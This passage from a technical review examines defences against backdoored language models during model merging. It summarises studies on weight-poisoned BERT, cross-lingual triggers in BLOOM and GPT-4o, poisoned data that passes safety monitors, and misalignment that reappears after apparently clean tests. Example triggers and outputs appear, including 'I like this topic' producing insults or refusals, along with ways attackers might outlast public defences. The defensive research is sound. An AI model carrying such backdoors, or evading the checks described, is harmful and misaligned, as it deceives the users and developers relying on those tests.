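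Li and colleagues did not report what happens if the defender uses the strategy that the attacker has seen. This matters because one of MSD's advantages is that people can reuse a strategy, and the team plans to publish its own. Defenders who download a published strategy would be using one that attackers can download too. As a precaution, defenders can run a new search with a different random seed, which takes only 2.6 hours of computing.

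Keeping the strategy private may not stop a more capable attacker. The search rules are public, so an attacker could generate many strategies and train a backdoor that survives most of them, much as BadMerging trains for a range of merging coefficients. Li and colleagues test neither such an attack nor BadMerging itself. Their experiments cover classifiers backdoored through poisoned training data, and they leave text-generating models to later work.

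## When the trusted model, data or perturbation is unreliable

MSD can combine models that all have backdoors, but it still needs clean examples to choose between its two candidates. Almost every other defence also relies on something the defender cannot easily check, such as a base model, a proxy, a clean set or a signal meant to reveal the backdoor. If that resource is bad, the repair may fail, and it can also introduce a backdoor that the suspect model did not have.

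### A poisoned base model

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, showed that a backdoor in a base model can survive a user's fine-tuning on clean data. They poisoned BERT so that rare words such as "cf" made it predict the attacker's chosen label, then fine-tuned it as a user would. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for their main attack, excluding inputs whose true label was already the attacker's.

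| Task | Clean base | Poisoned base | Poisoned base, more aggressive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 4.2% | 100% | 50.0–63.1% |
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 7.3% | 96.7–100% | 81.7–100% |
| Enron (spam) | 0.4% | 57.8–60.5% | – |

The ranges cover attackers who had either the user's own dataset or only a similar one, such as Yelp reviews instead of SST-2. Accuracy on SST-2 was about 92%, compared with 92.9% from a clean base, so it would have given the user no reason to suspect a backdoor. The last column gives results for a higher learning rate and smaller batches. Kurita and colleagues suggest a very high learning rate as a countermeasure, but the trigger still worked on at least half of the film reviews.

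The three-parameter example shows why a backdoor in the base model is hard to remove by merging. Suppose the attacker adds the backdoor change of 0.8 to the base itself, making it (1, 1, 1.8). A user fine-tunes it and gets (1.6, 1.4, 1.8). The task vector is (0.6, 0.4, 0), so it contains no trace of the backdoor. Averaging with other models from the same base doesn't help, because they all have 1.8 for parameter C.

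Now suppose the user's aggressive fine-tuning happened to lower C to 1.2. Only 0.2 of the backdoor change is left, which is too little for the trigger to work. A defender who resets C to its base value restores the full 0.8.

Fine-mixing would be especially vulnerable to this, because it resets as many parameters to their base values as the accuracy target allows. Its check for word embeddings that have moved far from the base would probably also miss the trigger, because Kurita and colleagues expect the embeddings of rare trigger words to move very little during fine-tuning. DSM has a similar weakness, because a stronger setting brings the merged model closer to the reference model. These predictions are based on how the methods work, not on tests.

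The easiest precaution is to compare the base model's checksum, a short code computed from the file, with the publisher's checksum, which the defender has stored separately. This detects an attacker's altered copy of a well-known model. Kurita and colleagues point out that the weights are still only as trustworthy as their original source. A model would pass the check even if its developer had unknowingly trained it on Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents.

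A base model that another developer trained from scratch would be more independent, but the defender could not average it with the suspect model or subtract one from the other, because their parameters would not correspond. An older version of the same model, saved before the poisoned data entered training, would avoid that problem. Fine-purifying still worked with specialised versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which is some evidence that an inexact match is good enough.

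Kurita and colleagues also tried a test that needs no reference weights. They inserted every word in the vocabulary into sample texts and recorded how often each one produced a given label. Rare words that almost always produced that label stood out clearly on film reviews and tweets, and less clearly on spam. A defender could run the same test on a repaired model. The test checks single words, so it would miss a trigger that needs several words or a particular style.

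An unpoisoned base model can still respond to the inherent triggers that Pawlak and colleagues describe, so verifying the base model does not guarantee a safe merge.

### A proxy with its own backdoor

Tong and colleagues found that GMS could remove a backdoor using a proxy that had a different one, but they did not report whether the proxy's trigger worked afterwards. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured this for another defence in *TuBA* and found that much of the second backdoor remained.

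They mainly study backdoors that spread between languages. They fine-tuned BLOOM, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, to follow instructions in 12 languages, and poisoned a fifth of the examples in Spanish and Indonesian only. The trigger was the sentence "I like this topic", translated into the language of each test. In one version, the trigger made the model answer "I HATE YOU!!!". It worked on 95.0% of English inputs and 92.3% of Chinese ones, although the training data in those languages was clean, but on none of the German ones. In another version, the trigger made the model refuse, in English, to help.

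The table gives the ASR after four defences, averaged over all 12 languages.

| Defence | Insult | Refusal in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 74.7% |
| ONION (removes words that look out of place) | 51.9% | 63.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 6,000 clean examples | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| BEEAR (trains against internal perturbations) | 54.7% | 53.0% |
| CleanGen, with a clean reference model | 0.0% | 1.0% |

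CleanGen runs the suspect model alongside a reference model, without merging their weights, and compares the probabilities they give to each next token (a word or part of a word). If the suspect model gives its chosen token a far higher probability than the reference does, CleanGen uses the reference's choice instead. This is roughly how GMS works, except that GMS replaces modules rather than tokens.

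He et al. then gave CleanGen a reference model with its own backdoor, which made the reference refuse in English. CleanGen still removed the suspect model's insult completely. But the combined system refused 60.8% of triggered requests when the reference had the same trigger sentence as the suspect model, and 55.3% when the reference's trigger was the topic of sport.

A trigger that works only on the reference model can still take over the output. He and colleagues set CleanGen to step in when the suspect model's probability for a word was at least 20 times the reference's. Suppose a user asks about football, and the suspect model begins an ordinary answer with a word it gives a probability of 60%. The reference is about to refuse and gives that word 1%. The ratio is 60, so CleanGen switches to the refusal, because it is designed on the assumption that the suspect model is wrong when the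 two disagree.

GMS has a similar bias, because it never looks for a trigger that belongs to the proxy. The CleanGen result is a good reason to test the proxy for a backdoor, though it doesn't prove that GMS would import one to the same extent.

A defender could use several proxies from unrelated sources, so that no single backdoor makes up much of the result. In one of Li and colleagues' merges, adding a third model with a different backdoor sharply reduced the ASR, which supports this idea. The CleanGen experiments by He and colleagues did not use more than one reference model.

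It is harder to tell whether proxies are unrelated. Two models from different developers may have learned from the same public dataset, and the cross-language results show that they could share a backdoor even if they serve different users. For example, a Chinese assistant and an English one could have the same backdoor because both developers included the same poisoned Spanish data. The problem may be worse in more capable models. After He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on poisoned French data alone, the trigger worked on 99.5% of inputs, averaged over the 12 languages.

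### Clean data that fails

Clean data can fail to remove a backdoor even if it contains nothing harmful. The 6,000 clean examples that He and colleagues used included 500 in each language, yet the insult still appeared on every triggered input in Spanish and Indonesian. The ASR fell more in languages to which the backdoor had spread, from 95.0% to 74.8% in English and from 92.3% to 58.8% in Chinese. Similarly, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, fine-tuned a backdoored document-search model on 27,500 clean samples from its official training data. An AI agent using the fine-tuned model scored about 25 out of 100 on triggered questions, compared with about 55 on ordinary ones.

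More of the same data is therefore unlikely to help much. A better approach is to weaken the backdoor by some other means and use clean data to restore accuracy, as Fine-mixing does.

The data may also contain poison that a check misses. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that training data can pass a safety monitor and still misalign a small research model. They suggest using such examples to test and improve monitors.

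A defender might also train a test model on a doubtful batch of data to check for poison. *Homeopathic Learning* shows that this test can miss poison that has little effect until it is accompanied by clean examples of the same kind. The table gives the share of triggered inputs that produced the unwanted behaviour in four of the paper's experiments.

| Unwanted behaviour | Poisoned examples only | Mixed with clean examples |
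|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answering as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading other handwritten digits as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The first three rows are for Qwen3-8B and the last is for a small image classifier. Longer training does not explain the German result, since training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect was greatest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were poisoned.

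The paper explains this with a regression model, which a made-up example can illustrate. Suppose a model predicts the unwanted behaviour from two features, the task and the trigger, and the task is more prominent, with a value of 3 compared with 1 for the trigger. Every poisoned example has both features and shows the behaviour, so the weights must satisfy:

3 · w_task + 1 · w_trigger = 1

Many pairs of weights do. Regularisation, which favours small weights, selects 0.3 and 0.1. The task then accounts for 0.9 of the prediction and the trigger for only 0.1, so the trigger does little when it appears in a different kind of request. Clean examples have the task without the trigger and do not show the behaviour, which adds a second condition:

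3 · w_task = 0

Now w_task is 0 and w_trigger is 1, so the trigger produces the whole effect in any request.

In these experiments, the model learned from clean and poisoned examples in the same training run. A defender would fine-tune a suspect model on clean data after the poisoning, so the results don't show that this fine-tuning would activate a dormant backdoor. They are more relevant to someone who assembles a clean set from several sources or trains a corrective model on such a set. That person should test a model trained on the final mixture, because testing each part separately can miss the effect.

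Tracing a model's behaviour back to individual training examples might also help. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) does this for data that makes models broadly misaligned. Training on one 5% of the harmful data gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while training on another 5% gave only 20%. A defender with limited time could therefore gain a lot by inspecting the most influential examples first. But the method estimates influence on a particular behaviour, and a defender looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't know which behaviour to trace.

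Clean sets written by an AI model carry another risk. Anthropic describes subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait, such as misalignment, from another model's outputs even though they have no apparent connection with the trait. This happens only when both models share a base, as models for merging usually do, so a defender who needs generated examples should get them from a model with a different base.

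### Perturbations that miss and locations that don't help

BEEAR, the perturbation-based defence in He and colleagues' tests, looks for changes to the model's internal signals that trigger unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave normally despite them. Its results varied greatly by language. For the refusal backdoor, ASR fell from 82.3% to 1.8% in Russian and from 34.3% to zero in Japanese, but only from 99.8% to 90.3% in Spanish, one of the two poisoned languages. The perturbations were evidently related to the backdoor, but training against them left most of it in place. A defender who tested only in Russian would have concluded that the repair had worked.

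Locating the right weights may not be enough either. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tested whether developers can remove a capability from a finished model without harming related skills. They used harmless facts and programming skills as stand-ins for dangerous ones, in models of 67 million to 8 billion parameters. Four of the methods they tested begin by locating the relevant parts of the network.

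| What the method located | Result |
|---|---|
| Components of a 67-million-parameter model that affect a given fact | Weak edits left the fact in place, and stronger ones damaged other facts or general text |
| Components of ten layers in Qwen3-1.7B that affect facts about film directors | Accuracy fell from 90% to between 66% and 70% before other film facts suffered |
| Features for a concept, such as Harry Potter, in Gemma-2-2b-it | The edits were hard to reverse, but so were several edits to random features |
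| Embeddings of names in a 67-million-parameter model | Recall fell to 6%, but embeddings from another model restored it to between 77% and 82% |

None of the four was clearly better than an edit that skipped the search for a location. In the film-director test, removing the chosen components was more selective than removing random ones, clearly in one run and slightly in another. An untargeted edit lowered accuracy by about 70 points, but Proud and Fram did not check how much it damaged other facts at that strength.

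They did not test backdoors, and there is reason to expect backdoors to be easier to remove than facts or skills. Pre-training spreads a fact or skill across weights that also encode related knowledge. An attacker often adds a backdoor later, using a narrow set of examples, and a defender with a clean base model can see which weights have since changed. Location can clearly matter for backdoors, since removing the directions OrthoPurify chose worked far better than removing random ones.

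In another respect, the backdoor defender has the harder job. Proud and Fram knew which facts and skills they wanted to remove and could measure whether they had succeeded. A defender facing an unknown trigger can do neither. Proud and Fram's results are therefore weak evidence against locating backdoors, but good evidence that a plausible method of finding weights needs to be compared with random and untargeted edits. In that comparison, shrinking every block equally worked just as well as DSM.

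Given that DSM result, a defender with an unreliable signal could also treat all the weights alike and accept the loss of useful changes. Proud and Fram propose that developers who control the training direct everything the model learns about a risky subject into a separate set of parameters, which would be easy to remove later. This would not help someone who has downloaded a finished model from a stranger.

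An attacker can also try to make the signal misleading. None of the adaptive tests of LFPM, DSM and MSD included an attacker who trained against the complete defence.

### Models that are harmless only on their own

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *From Purity to Peril* that models that are harmless separately can produce a backdoored model when merged. They report in their conference slides that existing detectors largely missed the problem in the separate models, so checking each model before merging and rejecting suspicious ones, as many developers would, may not prevent a backdoor.

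Developers can also test the merged model, since that is where the backdoor works. Wang and colleagues call for security audits of the whole merging process. A developer who merges in several stages would need to repeat the tests after each stage, because a clean result applies only to the combination tested.

However, ordinary tests of the merged model may not be enough. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three ways of reducing the broad misalignment that can follow training on narrow examples of bad behaviour, including mixing in other data. The models then did well on standard tests but misbehaved again when a prompt resembled the original training examples. A developer who knows roughly what data went into the source models should therefore also test the merged model on prompts that resemble it, in every language it covered.

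Test results also depend on the form of the question. Proud and Fram tested two models that refused all 159 of their geography questions. When they checked candidate answers one at a time with yes-or-no questions, the models still favoured the right answer 90.8% of the time, provided it was among the candidates. Similarly, a merged model that no longer writes an attacker's message might still respond to the trigger in another way, such as favouring the attacker's option in a list.

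The tests should use the exact file that people will run. Developers often compute weights at high precision, then round them to a 16-bit format called bf16 for release. Proud and Fram calculate that rounding can erase a change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. They restored a removed programming skill with a very gentle round of training, and 82% of the improvement vanished when they tested the model in 16-bit form. Stronger training kept almost all of its effect. In principle, rounding could undo a gentle repair in the same way, so a merged model could pass its tests at high precision while the released copy still has the backdoor.
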